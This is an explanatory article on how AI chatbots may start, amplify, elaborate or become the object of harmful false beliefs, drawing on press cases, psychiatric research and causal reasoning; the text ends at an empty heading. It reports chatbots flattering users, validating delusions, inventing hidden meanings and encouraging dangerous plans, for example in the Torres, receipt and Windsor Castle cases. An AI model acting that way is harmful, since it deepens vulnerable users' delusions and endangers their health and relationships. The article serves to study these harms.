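# The Causal Roles of AI Chatbots in Harmful False Beliefs

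## The cases and the terms

An AI chatbot is a program that answers a user's messages with text it generates. The best known, OpenAI's ChatGPT, appeared in late 2022. Since then, some people have come out of long conversations with chatbots holding false beliefs that damaged their health or marriages, and a few have died. Psychiatrists, journalists and computer scientists disagree about what the chatbot contributed. It may have started the belief, strengthened one that was already there, supplied its details, or become the thing the belief was about. Evidence for one of these causal claims can be poor evidence for another.

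### How the concern arose

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard raised the possibility in an August 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, before anyone had verified a case. He had been trying out ChatGPT, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, and had a "gut feeling" that it could be risky for people prone to delusions. A chatbot's replies feel like a person's even though the user knows they come from a machine, and he thought this contradiction might feed psychosis in someone predisposed to it. Few users understand how the software works, which also leaves room for suspicion. His examples were imaginary. They included, according to PsyPost, a user who thinks a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot and another who believes he and ChatGPT have devised a plan to save the planet.

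Long before chatbots, psychiatrists met patients who believed that radios, televisions, satellites or computer chips were controlling them. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) suggest in *Characterizing the spiral* that chatbots may differ from these technologies by helping to build a delusion through sustained conversation. They offer this as a working hypothesis and leave open whether the mechanism is new or an old one made stronger.

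Press reports followed in 2025. On 4 May, *Rolling Stone* described a Reddit thread titled "Chatgpt induced psychosis", in a passage that Mind Matters quotes. A 27-year-old teacher had written that her partner was convinced ChatGPT gave him "the answers to the universe", and other users replied with similar stories about people close to them.

The New York Times' *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (June 2025) told three stories at length. Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant, used ChatGPT for spreadsheets before he began discussing with it the idea that reality is a computer simulation. Within about a week he believed he was trapped in a false universe. Following ChatGPT's replies, he stopped taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, took more ketamine and cut off friends and family. Allyson, a lonely mother of two, asked ChatGPT whether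 it could put her in touch with a higher plane, as a Ouija board supposedly does. It replied that "the guardians" were already answering, and she came to regard one of these entities, rather than her husband, as her true partner. Alexander Taylor, who had diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, had used ChatGPT for years without trouble before he fell in love with an entity he called Juliet. He became convinced that OpenAI had killed her, and died when he charged at police with a knife.

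The three cases differ in the person's mental health beforehand. Taylor had a serious psychiatric illness. Torres, by his own and his mother's account, had no history of illness that might cause a break with reality, though he had just been through a hard breakup. Within about a day of the newspaper's report, the technology writer Gruber (2025) disputed this. Gruber pointed to Torres's prescriptions, noted that Torres had brought up the simulation idea himself, and concluded that ChatGPT had fed the delusions of a man who was already unwell. The newspaper's account gives some support to both readings. Torres did raise the subject, but ChatGPT then asked whether he had ever felt reality glitch. He answered "not really", and ChatGPT went on to tell him that he was a soul planted in a false system to wake others. A prescription for anxiety is weak evidence of psychosis, but a rising dose of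 ketamine, which can itself distort a person's sense of reality, could instead explain part of what happened.

Some of those affected began to organise. Futurism traced one support group to people such as Etienne Brisson, a young business coach in Quebec who had found almost no help after someone close to him needed medical treatment for such an episode. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the group, the Human Line, had around 200 members by January 2026. One of its moderators was Allan Brooks, a user who had become convinced that he had made a mathematical discovery. The associated Human Line Project also collects cases. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) put its total at almost 300. By May 2026 the total had reached 414 cases from 31 countries, according to a BBC investigation relayed by The Asia Business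 Daily's *"Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife"* (2026).

Those totals show that many people in many places tell a similar story. They can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many comparable users never came forward. People who approach a project about harm from AI have also usually decided already that AI was to blame. Clinicians' impressions differ. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, said in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* that he had expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but it never came. Østergaard is "quite certain" that chatbots can cause delusions, though he adds that his opinion is of little interest until someone tests it. In August 2026, *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) described a man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness,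 who became severely deluded over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use. Østergaard's original hypothesis was about vulnerable people and did not require a case like this.

Journalists began calling all of this "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, use the phrase only as a descriptive label, and Torous complains that people now apply it to any case involving a chatbot. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist in training at the University of California, San Francisco, objects that the phrase implies chatbots cause the psychosis. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* he proposes "AI-associated psychosis" instead, because heavy chatbot use might be a symptom. One of his patients takes many showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania but don't cause it, and a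 person developing psychosis might similarly start talking to a chatbot more, and about stranger things.

### Mistakes, conspiracy beliefs and delusions

*Psychosis* is a loss of contact with reality. Its main symptoms, according to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, are delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thinking. A person can have delusions without the other two. The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence" (quoted in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*). This definition concerns how a person holds a belief, so a delusion need not be strange.

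Most false beliefs are not delusions. Suppose a man thinks his tap water is unsafe. If he has misread a notice from the water company and changes his mind when a neighbour shows him the right date, he was simply mistaken. If he thinks the company and the town council are hiding contamination from everyone, he holds a *conspiracy belief*, which explains events as the secret plot of a powerful group. Some plots are real, so such a belief needs checking like any other. Conspiracy beliefs can be very hard to change, but people usually learn them from others, share them, and see the whole public as the victim, whereas delusions tend to be private and to centre on the believer.

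Psychiatrists use the term *overvalued idea* for a belief that falls between the two. It dominates a person's life, although he can still admit some doubt when pressed. The man has an overvalued idea if he has spent his savings on filters and talks of little else, but concedes that the next test might prove him wrong. He has a delusion if he believes instead that his neighbours are dosing his pipes to control his thoughts, and takes every clean test as proof that they have bribed the laboratory.

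Real cases can fit more than one of these categories. Torres's certainty looked fixed for days, but it gave way when ChatGPT's suggestions for raising a twenty-dollar subscription fee failed. He confronted the chatbot, accepted its new story that it had been manipulating him, and came to believe instead that it was a sentient AI whose morality he had to protect. Augustin and colleagues think that in previously healthy people the process may have more to do with overvalued ideas, social influence and ordinary confirmation bias than with the disordered thought of schizophrenia. If they are right, research on conspiracy beliefs is as relevant to these cases as psychiatry is.

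A false belief is *harmful* when holding it causes serious distress, or when acting on it damages someone's health, money, relationships or safety. The diagnosis does not determine whether a belief is harmful, since many people with odd beliefs about the cosmos live normally, while an ordinary mistake about a drug dose can kill. Chandra and colleagues give the example of a person who half suspects that vaccines are dangerous. She may still keep her appointment, and the damage comes once she is confident enough to cancel it. They use the term *delusional spiral* for a conversation in which a person, who need not be clinically ill, grows increasingly confident in something false.

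### Why chatbots tend to agree

Three facts about chatbots recur in nearly every explanation of these cases.

First, each reply depends on the conversation so far. A language model, the software behind a chatbot, continues a text piece by piece, drawing each piece from those likely to follow everything before it. In a chat, that text normally includes the user's earlier messages and the chatbot's own replies, up to a length limit, so a premise the user introduced on Monday can still shape the answers on Thursday. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that a user's position may build up across many messages without ever appearing in the latest one. Models also copy a user's message length and vocabulary, and Augustin and colleagues describe how a user can, knowingly or not, coax a chatbot out of its usual role as a helpful assistant and into another character.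 About five days into his spiral, Torres wrote that a message urging him to get mental help had appeared and then vanished. ChatGPT attributed this to "the Pattern's hand", an explanation drawn from the story the two had been building.

The second fact is *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and validate what they say even when it is false or unwise. Training is part of the cause. Developers show people pairs of replies, ask which is better, and fit a scoring model to the choices. They then adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. Shapira and colleagues worked out when this makes sycophancy worse. In the standard idealised version of the procedure, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is its score and β measures how strongly training favours high scores, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose that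 before this training a model agrees with a user's false claim half the time and corrects it half the time, and that agreeing replies score one point higher. Agreement rises to about 73 percent when β is 1 and 88 percent when β is 2. Training can therefore turn a slight existing preference for agreement into a strong one.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. The update can't explain every case, since some of the experiences that The New York Times described began before it and others continued after it.

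More recent measurements suggest that people prefer agreeable replies less strongly than is usually assumed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) scored replies in three large collections of human choices. In the collection with the widest gap, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5 percent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, with the rest tied. In another, the two rates were almost equal. The preference for agreement was often largest where the user was right and agreement was the proper answer. But among votes cast by users of an open comparison site, replies that validated mistaken moral and interpersonal claims had a 23-point lead. Human approval therefore does contribute to sycophancy, but how much depends on who rates the replies and what they are rating.

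The third fact is that many chatbots have memory. They store notes about a user, or a profile, and insert them into later conversations, so opening a new chat no longer gives a clean start. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models prewritten messages designed to invite agreement that the facts did not warrant. Placing a matching user profile just before the message raised the rate of such agreement by about 7 percentage points. A conversation revealing someone else's personality also raised it, while a long stretch of neutral analytical text lowered it slightly, so length alone does not explain the increase. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that memory systems made models more sycophantic than giving them the plain record of earlier chats did, and attributes much of the increase to the step that extracts what to remember. Plausibly, a summary keeps the user's opinion and drops the context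 that would have cast doubt on it.

Stored information about a user does not always make a model more sycophantic. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that stored profiles did not increase agreement in Llama 4 Scout, one of the models tested. OpenAI found that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad increase. All these experiments measure the models' replies. It is much harder to determine whether agreement in a reply changes what the reader believes.

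### Four roles

Torous and two colleagues, Matthew Flathers and Spencer Roux, have proposed sorting the clinical cases by what the chatbot did, under the names catalyst, amplifier, coauthor and object. The same division works for false beliefs in people who are not ill, with slightly plainer names. The man with the tap water can illustrate all four:

- *Initiating role:* he has no worries about his water until he asks a chatbot why his kettle is furring up, and the reply persuades him that the council is adding a sedative.
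- *Amplifying role:* he already suspects the water, raises it with the chatbot every evening, and after a month of agreement is certain.
- *Elaborating role:* he suspects something but has no idea what, and the chatbot supplies a chemical, a motive and a plan for shutting off the street's supply.
- *Object role:* he comes to believe that the chatbot is a conscious being which the water company has imprisoned.

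One conversation can involve several of these roles at once, and each calls for a different remedy. A company whose chatbot initiates false beliefs would have to find out why it produces such claims unprompted. To reduce amplification, the company would work on the chatbot's agreement with users and its memory. Those changes would not be enough to address elaboration, because a chatbot can supply a dangerous plan without praising the user. The object role calls for changes in how the chatbot describes itself.

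The chatbot's role helps a doctor predict what will happen if the patient stops using it. Torous imagines someone in the early stages of schizophrenia who decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers. The chatbot is the object of this delusion, and the illness will probably keep developing without it. He contrasts this person with a patient whose illness was under control until a fake romance with a chatbot began to keep her awake all night. She has lost sleep and company, which both protect against relapse, so ending the late-night conversations could help her considerably.

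A court would ask whether the harm would have happened anyway. If the chatbot set off a belief in a man with no sign of illness, the harm may well not have happened without it. If he was already ill, the court would have to separate what the chatbot added from what the illness would have done on its own. If his heavy use was only a symptom, like the showers of Sarma's patient, the chatbot did not cause the harm, even if the transcript is alarming.

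## Four roles and the tests that would separate them

The typology of four roles appeared in *Beyond artificial intelligence psychosis*, a 2026 article in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The abstract suggests that clinicians could use the roles to spot worrying patterns of chatbot use, and that companies could use them to design safeguards against particular harms.

### Examples and clinical use

The abstract's example of the initiating role is a father whose question about pi grew into more than 300 hours of conversation and a delusion about formulas that could alter reality. The details match the story of Allan Brooks, the support-group moderator. For the amplifying role, the abstract's example is an Australian woman with early symptoms of psychosis, who got worse when a chatbot validated her distorted beliefs. For the elaborating role, it is the man who broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow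 after an AI companion encouraged his plan. For the object role, it is a Florida man, evidently Alexander Taylor, whose grief at losing a ChatGPT persona ended in a fatal encounter with the police.

Knowing the chatbot's role helps a clinician decide what to investigate. If the chatbot seems to have initiated the belief, Augustin and colleagues would look for factors that also draw healthy people into cults, such as having no one around who disagrees. If the chatbot amplified a belief, they expect it to have acted on weaknesses that come with the illness, such as a tendency to reach firm conclusions from very little evidence. Treating the illness then matters at least as much as limiting chatbot use. If the chatbot has been elaborating the belief, the clinician needs to check the transcripts to see whether the story now includes a plan. Someone whose delusion is about the chatbot may experience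 the loss of a persona as a death, as Taylor did, so taking it away abruptly is also risky.

Summaries of the typology differ on where initiation ends and amplification begins. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) and Lehrer's *What is 'AI Psychosis'?* both count a chatbot as an amplifier when it worsens *prodromal* symptoms, the milder suspicion, withdrawal or odd ideas that often come before a first psychotic episode. Torous, however, described amplifier cases to the Harvard Gazette as involving patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions, and catalyst cases as involving people with no previous psychotic illness.

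A hypothetical student grows more suspicious over three months and tells no doctor. She then spends a month talking to a chatbot and breaks down. By Torous's wording the chatbot was a catalyst, because she had no recorded illness. By the other wording it was an amplifier. Amplifier is the better label because her illness was already under way, but only a careful history from her and her family would reveal that. A count of cases initiated by chatbots will therefore tend to be too high if it treats the absence of a diagnosis as the absence of illness.

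### Three questions behind the four roles

The roles do not exclude each other, because they describe different things. Whether a chatbot initiated a belief or amplified it depends on the user's state beforehand. Whether it elaborated the belief depends on what its replies added, and whether it is the object depends on what the belief is about. A doctor who gives a case a single label therefore answers only one of these questions.

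The press cases look different once the three answers stand side by side.

| Case | User's state beforehand | What the chatbot added | What the belief was about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Brooks | No known mental illness | Support for a mathematical theory, over 300 hours | Mathematics |
| Alexander Taylor | Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder | Replies in the character of "Juliet" | The chatbot |
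| Eugene Torres | Disputed: no known psychosis, but anxiety medication and ketamine | A story about planted souls, and advice on drugs and family | Reality as a simulation, later the chatbot itself |

The typology uses Taylor as its example of the object role. That label correctly identifies what his delusion was about, but he also had two serious diagnoses, so the chatbot may have amplified his illness as well. A company that read only the label "object" might fix how its chatbot describes itself but not how it responds to people who are already ill. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) has a table of reported cases with separate columns for the person's earlier vulnerability and the part the chatbot played, such as romantic partner, spiritual guide or oracle.

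Roles can also change during a case. ChatGPT first supplied much of the content of Torres's belief, and became the object of his belief only after he had confronted it.

A chatbot can initiate a belief only once, and every later message that supports the belief amplifies it. A doctor who sees only the last month of a conversation will therefore see the chatbot as an amplifier, even if it initiated the belief. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) observes that most reported cases begin with innocuous everyday use and drift gradually from there, so any messages that initiated the belief may be months old and look harmless.

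The typology has no name for a chatbot that made no difference. Torous assigns the object role to the chatbot in his imagined case of a patient with early schizophrenia, who would have become ill anyway. But "object" describes only what the belief is about, and a chatbot can be the object of a delusion that it also caused. To find out whether it did, one has to ask what would have happened without the chatbot.

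### What would have happened without the chatbot

Torous tests the roles by imagining each case without the chatbot, as he did with the early schizophrenia and the late-night romance. He calls a chatbot a "catalyst" only when someone who was unlikely to develop the illness started using it and then showed signs of the illness. He wants doctors to ask whether the AI was the catalyst instead of whether a case is AI psychosis.

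He is comfortable saying that such cases are very rare, and he thinks the other roles are more common. This is a clinician's impression, and a chatbot's part in an illness is easy to miss if nobody asks about it. But he has good reason to distrust press reports. They often leave out a family history of psychosis, and the people they describe have often gone days without sleep and company, which can by itself push a predisposed person into psychosis.

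His examples mix two comparisons. One is between the patient's actual life and a life in which he never used the chatbot. The other is between continuing to use the chatbot and giving it up now. Suppose the man with the tap water becomes convinced in March, while talking to a chatbot, and loses his account in June. If he is still convinced in August, the chatbot is not a *sustaining cause* of the belief by then, though it may well have been the *starting cause*. If his conviction fades over the summer, the chatbot was probably sustaining it, though he may have brought the idea to the chatbot himself.

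Psychiatrists already record this difference. They distinguish precipitating factors, which set off an episode, from perpetuating factors, which keep it going, and from predisposing factors, which made the person vulnerable. Au Yeung and colleagues argue against a new diagnosis partly on the grounds that chatbot use fits this existing scheme, much as a bereavement or a drug does.

A third comparison is with a chatbot that gave different answers. Without any chatbot, the man might have gone to an online forum full of people who fear the water and become just as convinced there. A chatbot that explained the latest test results might have settled his worry in an evening. If so, the agreeable chatbot made no difference compared with having no chatbot, but a large one compared with having an accurate chatbot. The comparison with an accurate chatbot is usually more useful to a company, which can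 change its chatbot's replies but has little influence over where else a worried man would turn.

In each comparison, the chatbot is a *but-for cause* if the outcome would not have happened without it. The outcome must be specified too. If a man would have become suspicious of his water anyway, but would not have shut off the street's supply without a plan drawn up by a chatbot, the chatbot is a but-for cause of the shutoff but not of his suspicion.

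But-for tests fail when there are two causes and each would have been enough. Suppose the man reads the forum and talks to the chatbot every day, and either alone would have convinced him. He would still hold the belief if either one were removed, so a strict but-for test counts neither as a cause, even though something persuaded him.

### Several causes that suffice together

More often, no single factor is enough. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes a disease as the result of a set of component causes that together suffice to produce it. Every component is necessary for that set to produce the disease, but other sets that lack some of these components can also produce it. Smoking, for example, causes lung cancer only in combination with other factors that make a smoker susceptible, and some people develop lung cancer without smoking.

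The philosopher J. L. Mackie described causes in much the same way in the 1960s. When investigators say that a short circuit caused a house fire, they mean that it was a necessary part of the conditions that started this fire. They know that it would not have started a fire without flammable material nearby, and that a dropped match could also have burned the house down.

*Lost in Delusion* includes a case that could fit this pattern. A 41-year-old man developed persecutory and grandiose beliefs involving AI after long use of it at work. He was also taking anabolic or hormone supplements and hardly sleeping, and he had previously had a drug-induced psychosis. Suppose the episode required the AI use, the supplements, the lost sleep and the existing vulnerability. Removing any one would then have prevented it, so each accounts for 100 percent of the episode, and the four shares add up to 400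 percent. We can still ask whether he would have fallen ill without the chatbot, but asking what percentage of his illness came from it makes no sense.

Epidemiologists call such a combination *synergism*. *On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) reports Olli Miettinen's definition, that there are instances in which the effect needs both of two risk factors. Rothman and Greenland write that the strength of a component cause depends on how common its complementary causes are. If heavy chatbot use led to psychosis only in people who were both predisposed and short of sleep, a study of well-rested office workers would find almost no effect, while a study of predisposed students before their exams might find a large one, even though the chatbot could be the same in both. A low average risk therefore doesn't rule out that the chatbot was decisive for the few people who fell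 ill.

### A worked example with rates

Nobody can rerun a patient's life without the chatbot, so researchers have to compare groups. The following figures are hypothetical. Suppose that over one year, psychosis begins in 30 of every 100,000 people who do not use chatbots heavily, and in 45 of every 100,000 who do. The *relative risk* is 45 divided by 30, or 1.5. The *excess fraction*, the proportion of cases among heavy users that exceeds what one would expect without heavy use, is

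(1.5 − 1) / 1.5 = 1/3.

So 15 of the 45 cases are extra. If the two groups were alike in every other relevant way, those 15 would not have happened that year without the heavy use. The figures don't show which of the 45 people they are.

Real groups are unlikely to be so alike. In a survey of 1,003 young adults that Nagata and colleagues describe, those with an elevated risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using generative AI intensively. This may be partly because heavy use is sometimes an early symptom, as Sarma suggested, or because loneliness is linked to both heavy use and psychosis. Psychosis would then be more common among heavy users even if chatbots did nothing to cause it.

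Even if researchers solve this problem and the groups match perfectly, the excess fraction is misleading if the chatbot only brings forward an illness that was coming anyway. Suppose heavy use makes every onset happen up to six months sooner but creates no new illness. In the first year, the heavy users have the 30 cases that were due that year plus 15 that were due in the first half of the next, for a total of 45. The relative risk is again 1.5 and the excess fraction is one third, even though none of the 45 would have stayed well without heavy use.

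A one-year study cannot show the difference, but longer follow-up would. After two years there would be 75 cases among the heavy users and 60 in the other group, so the excess fraction would fall to one fifth. After ten years, with 315 cases against 300, it would be just under 5 percent. If the chatbot kept creating new illness at the original rate, the fraction would stay at one third.

The one-third figure can also understate the chatbot's harm. In the example, the chatbot affected all 45 people who fell ill in the first year, not only the 15 excess cases, because each of them would otherwise have fallen ill later. Falling ill earlier is itself an injury, particularly for someone who would have finished school or found a job in the meantime. By the strict definition, the chatbot amplified these illnesses, because they were already developing. One third is therefore neither the share of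 these people who would have stayed well without the chatbot nor the share it harmed.

### The view that technology only supplies the theme

All these tests assume that the chatbot may have caused something, but some researchers think its presence in a delusion can be explained without that assumption. Patients have worked the technology of their day into their delusions for more than two centuries. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) begins its history in 1810, when John Haslam described James Tilly Matthews, a patient who believed that an "air loom" was controlling him with magnetically charged gases. Slovenian psychiatric records from 1881 to 2000 contain more delusions of influence and control after radio and television arrived, and American hospital records show technological themes increasing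 over the twentieth century.

A more recent study followed 228 patients whom one American programme treated for psychosis between 2016 and 2024. Of the 201 who had delusions, 104 had delusions involving technology, and the odds of such a theme rose by about 15 percent with each successive year of admission. These figures describe only people who were already psychotic, so the proportion with technology-related delusions can rise steeply even if the number of people with psychosis stays the same.

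The best argument for this view comes from Tausk's *The Origin of the Influencing Machine in Schizophrenia* (1919), which describes patients who complained of a mysterious apparatus made of cranks, levers, wires and batteries. They said their enemies, often doctors who had treated them, used it to show them pictures, drain off their thoughts and cause strange sensations in their bodies. Many other patients had the same complaints without believing in a machine. Some of them blamed telepathy, while others blamed nobody and felt that they had become strangers to themselves.

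Tausk was also convinced that the complaints came first. He thought that a patient first has unexplained feelings of change, then suspects that someone is causing them, and finally comes to believe in the machine because it satisfies a human need for an explanation. He inferred this sequence from patients at different stages, without having watched any one person pass through them all, and compared himself to a scientist who works out the life cycle of a parasite from separate blood cells. If he was right about the order, the machine could not have caused the illness.

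Later cases support him on one point. Bokhari and colleagues cite patients who had delusions about the internet although they had never used it or a computer. According to *Ever-present threats from information technology*, the patient was relatively unfamiliar with technology in almost all the reported cases. A person evidently does not need to use a technology to have delusions about it. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (Carlbring and Andersson, 2025) describes chatbots as the latest in this long series, a new medium for a familiar illness. On this account, a chatbot may be the object of a delusion without having helped cause it.

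That is persuasive for the object role, but it hardly applies to the other roles. Brooks's delusion was about mathematics, not technology, so the argument doesn't explain how the mathematics came to seem true to him over 300 hours. Torous makes a related point. He can convincingly tell a patient that the television is not talking to him, because television is a one-way medium, but the chatbot really did send the messages.

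Because those messages have dates, a doctor can check Tausk's claim about the order of events. His account fits well if the patient was already hearing insults in the street before he opened the chatbot. It fits badly if the first trace of the belief follows a suggestion from the chatbot and his family had noticed nothing odd until then. The transcript is not enough by itself, since patients conceal early stages of the illness and may not be aware of all of them, as Tausk warned.

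Au Yeung and colleagues find other differences in the reported cases. Delusions are the main symptom, hallucinations are rare, and users tend to willingly let the chatbot make their decisions, whereas Tausk's patients felt that something hostile had invaded them. These observations come mostly from press stories and single case reports, which over-represent dramatic episodes. Au Yeung and colleagues accept that in some cases the chatbot may have provided the content of a delusion that had other causes, and they leave open whether a chatbot can trigger psychosis in someone with no psychiatric history.

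Something similar may have happened before chatbots. In 2011, psychiatrists in Israel described three patients with internet-related psychosis and no earlier psychiatric history. All three were lonely or had suffered a recent loss, and had little experience with technology. These cases can't show that the internet made the patients ill, but they do show that the two-century series includes people without an established illness, not only people who were already ill and picked up a new vocabulary.

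Carlbring and Andersson concede that books and films do not converse, and that a chatbot's interactivity makes it easier for it to go along with a delusion. They deny that this amounts to a new illness, but not that a chatbot can make an old one worse, so their view allows for amplification and elaboration. Bokhari and colleagues favour the idea that culture supplies the themes of delusions, but they acknowledge as a weakness that one can count any new technology in a delusion as confirmation. A fair test would require predicting which themes will appear and disappear with which technologies, and nobody has run one.

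### The view that the belief is made jointly

The philosopher Lucy Osler raises a different objection in *Hallucinating with AI* (2025). She accepts that chatbots contribute to false beliefs, but she calls the result a *distributed delusion*, which spans the user and the chatbot and arises from their interaction, rather than an error that a machine passes to a person.

The idea comes from the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that a person's thinking can extend into the things and people he thinks with. Its standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. He looks up a museum's address there as other people would recall it from memory, so some philosophers count the notebook as part of his memory. Osler treats this as a matter of degree. A tool becomes more a part of someone's thinking the more he uses and trusts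 it, and the more closely it fits him. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation therefore counts for much more than a tourist's metro map, which hardly counts at all.

Unlike a notebook, a chatbot can also agree with its user. People check whether something is real by asking each other, as when someone who hears a faint ringing asks his partner whether she hears it too. Osler argues that a chatbot can stand in for the partner, even for users who know it is not a person, and that its agreement makes a private idea feel like a shared fact. Psychiatrists have long known that many patients do not act on their delusions; one who believes he is a general, for example, rarely tries to command anybody. With the Windsor Castle case in mind, Osler speculates that a companion's approval could help move a person from belief to action.

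Augustin and colleagues give a similar account from psychiatry. In their *amplification spiral*, three tendencies of chatbots reinforce each other. In *linguistic alignment*, the chatbot copies a user's words and sentence patterns. In *hyperpersonalised generation*, it produces new material to fit the user's ideas and history. The third tendency is sycophancy. They describe a man who asked ChatGPT to scan a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages. ChatGPT praised his eye, agreed that the receipt needed a full analysis, and claimed to find references to his mother, a former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. The suspicion came from the man, but ChatGPT supplied most of what it turned into and fitted this material to the information it had about him. Anything he wrote back would shape the next reply. A simulation by Dohnány and colleagues produced this kind of feedback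 between a paranoid user and a sycophantic chatbot.

Asking which part of such a belief came from whom seems pointless, like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width and how much from its height.

This is correct about shares, as the 41-year-old man's case suggests. When two causes work only together, no percentage describes the contribution of either. But we can still ask how changing one would change the result, just as halving a rectangle's width halves its area. In this case, we can keep the user as he is and change the replies. If ChatGPT had found only dishes and prices on the receipt, the man would probably have stayed suspicious for a while, but he would not have come away with a demonic symbol to think about. This comparison identifies what the chatbot elaborated without dividing up the finished belief.

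Osler also distinguishes errors that a chatbot introduces from those that a user brings to it. In one of her examples, Otto has replaced his notebook with a chatbot, which invents a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" and lists it among his favourite places. He walks around Manhattan looking for a museum that he seems to remember. In the cases that interest her more, the user brings the delusion and the chatbot affirms it and builds on it. So someone can accept her account of distributed thinking and still ask whether the chatbot initiated a belief or amplified one. For readers who think that minds don't extend beyond the skull, she offers the fallback that what chatbots invent and affirm can change how people understand themselves and the world, whether or not the chatbot forms part of anyone's mind.

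The spiral can also be divided into parts. Augustin and colleagues distinguish a pathway in which it acts on an existing vulnerability from one in which new beliefs appear in a healthy person, and they treat its three mechanisms as separate and possibly unequal in importance. They report some evidence for each mechanism alone but none yet that the three converge to produce delusions, and they write that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. The spiral also can't explain by itself why only a minority of users get into trouble, since most people who use chatbots encounter the same three tendencies.

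*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) separately estimates the user's effect on the chatbot, the chatbot's effect on the user, and the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. People usually group the first two together as sycophancy. The paper finds that the third did the most to sustain delusional content. A chatbot that has endorsed a false idea tends to stay consistent with it, so the user meets the idea again in later replies. Making chatbots readier to abandon what they said before might therefore help in a way that reducing flattery alone would not. Finding out whether users would then give up their beliefs would require an experiment that changes the chatbot's replies.

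## Shared delusions and cults: how people pass beliefs to each other

Psychiatrists have long used a crude experiment on delusions that two people share, separating the pair to see whose belief fades. In 1877 the French psychiatrists Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret named this condition *folie à deux*, "madness shared by two", but others had described it long before. *Crime and Folie À Deux* (1956) mentions a case that William Harvey noted in 1651, and a writer named Wier who in 1563 recommended separating nuns who all seemed possessed by demons.

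Folie à deux is psychiatry's main model of how one person comes to hold another's delusion, and several writers have applied it to chatbots. Another model comes from research on cults and may fit better when the user is not mentally ill.

### The four forms of folie à deux

Lasègue and Falret thought that an "active" partner, the more intelligent and authoritative of the two, created the delusion and imposed it on a "passive" one. They considered the passive partner "absurdly credulous" rather than truly psychotic. The delusion passed more easily if the two had lived closely together for a long time with little outside company, and if the delusion was plausible and played on the passive partner's hopes and fears. The passive partner often gave in only after an exhausting struggle. Lasègue and Falret expected the passive partner always to recover once the two were apart.

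In 1942 Alexander Gralnick reviewed 103 cases of shared delusion and described four forms. StatPearls, an online medical reference, summarizes them. The last column of the table adds the chatbot role that each form most resembles.

| Form | What happens | Nearest chatbot role |
|---|---|---|
| Imposed | A psychotic person passes a delusion to someone who is not psychotic. It soon disappears once they are apart. | Initiating |
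| Communicated | The second person resists for a long time, then accepts the delusion and keeps it after separation. | Initiating |
| Induced | Someone who is already psychotic takes on new delusions from another psychotic person. | Elaborating |
| Simultaneous | Two people who are close, and both predisposed, become psychotic together. | Amplifying, or none |

In the imposed and communicated forms, the second person did not hold the belief beforehand, so the first person has an initiating role. When the pair separate, an imposed delusion still depends on the first person, but a communicated delusion no longer does. The four chatbot roles do not capture this difference, although it would matter to a family deciding whether to take away someone's phone.

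The induced form mainly concerns the content of the delusion. DSM-5 no longer lists folie à deux as a separate disorder, but it mentions cases in which a dominant partner's delusion "provides content for delusional belief" in the other (quoted in Bhutani and Huremovic, 2021, *Folie a Deux*). This description is close to the definition of the elaborating role.

The simultaneous form is harder to apply to chatbots, because a chatbot can't fall ill alongside its user. The closest case is a user who is already becoming ill while his conversations with the chatbot grow stranger. The chatbot may be making him worse, or the conversations may only be a symptom, like the showers of Sarma's patient. None of the four forms corresponds to the object role, because Gralnick sorted cases by how the delusion arose, not by what it was about.

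Real pairs can be difficult to classify. Bhutani and Huremovic write that the second person does not resist in the imposed form, but the passive partners in Lasègue and Falret's cases often resisted. Bhutani and Huremovic also met a pair and could not tell who had influenced whom. A 47-year-old woman in hospital with a stomach infection demanded an FBI escort home. Her mother, who had been staying in her room, told the doctors that the room was "tapped and wired". The two had lived alone together for 27 years. The daughter had taken charge of the conversation by the end, but either of them could have started the belief.

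Mentjox, van Houten and Kooiman found in *Induced psychotic disorder* that partners in a shared delusion sometimes swap roles, and that influence can be circular. A chatbot transcript at least records which side first stated an idea, which no doctor can reconstruct from decades of unrecorded conversation between two people.

### What separation can show

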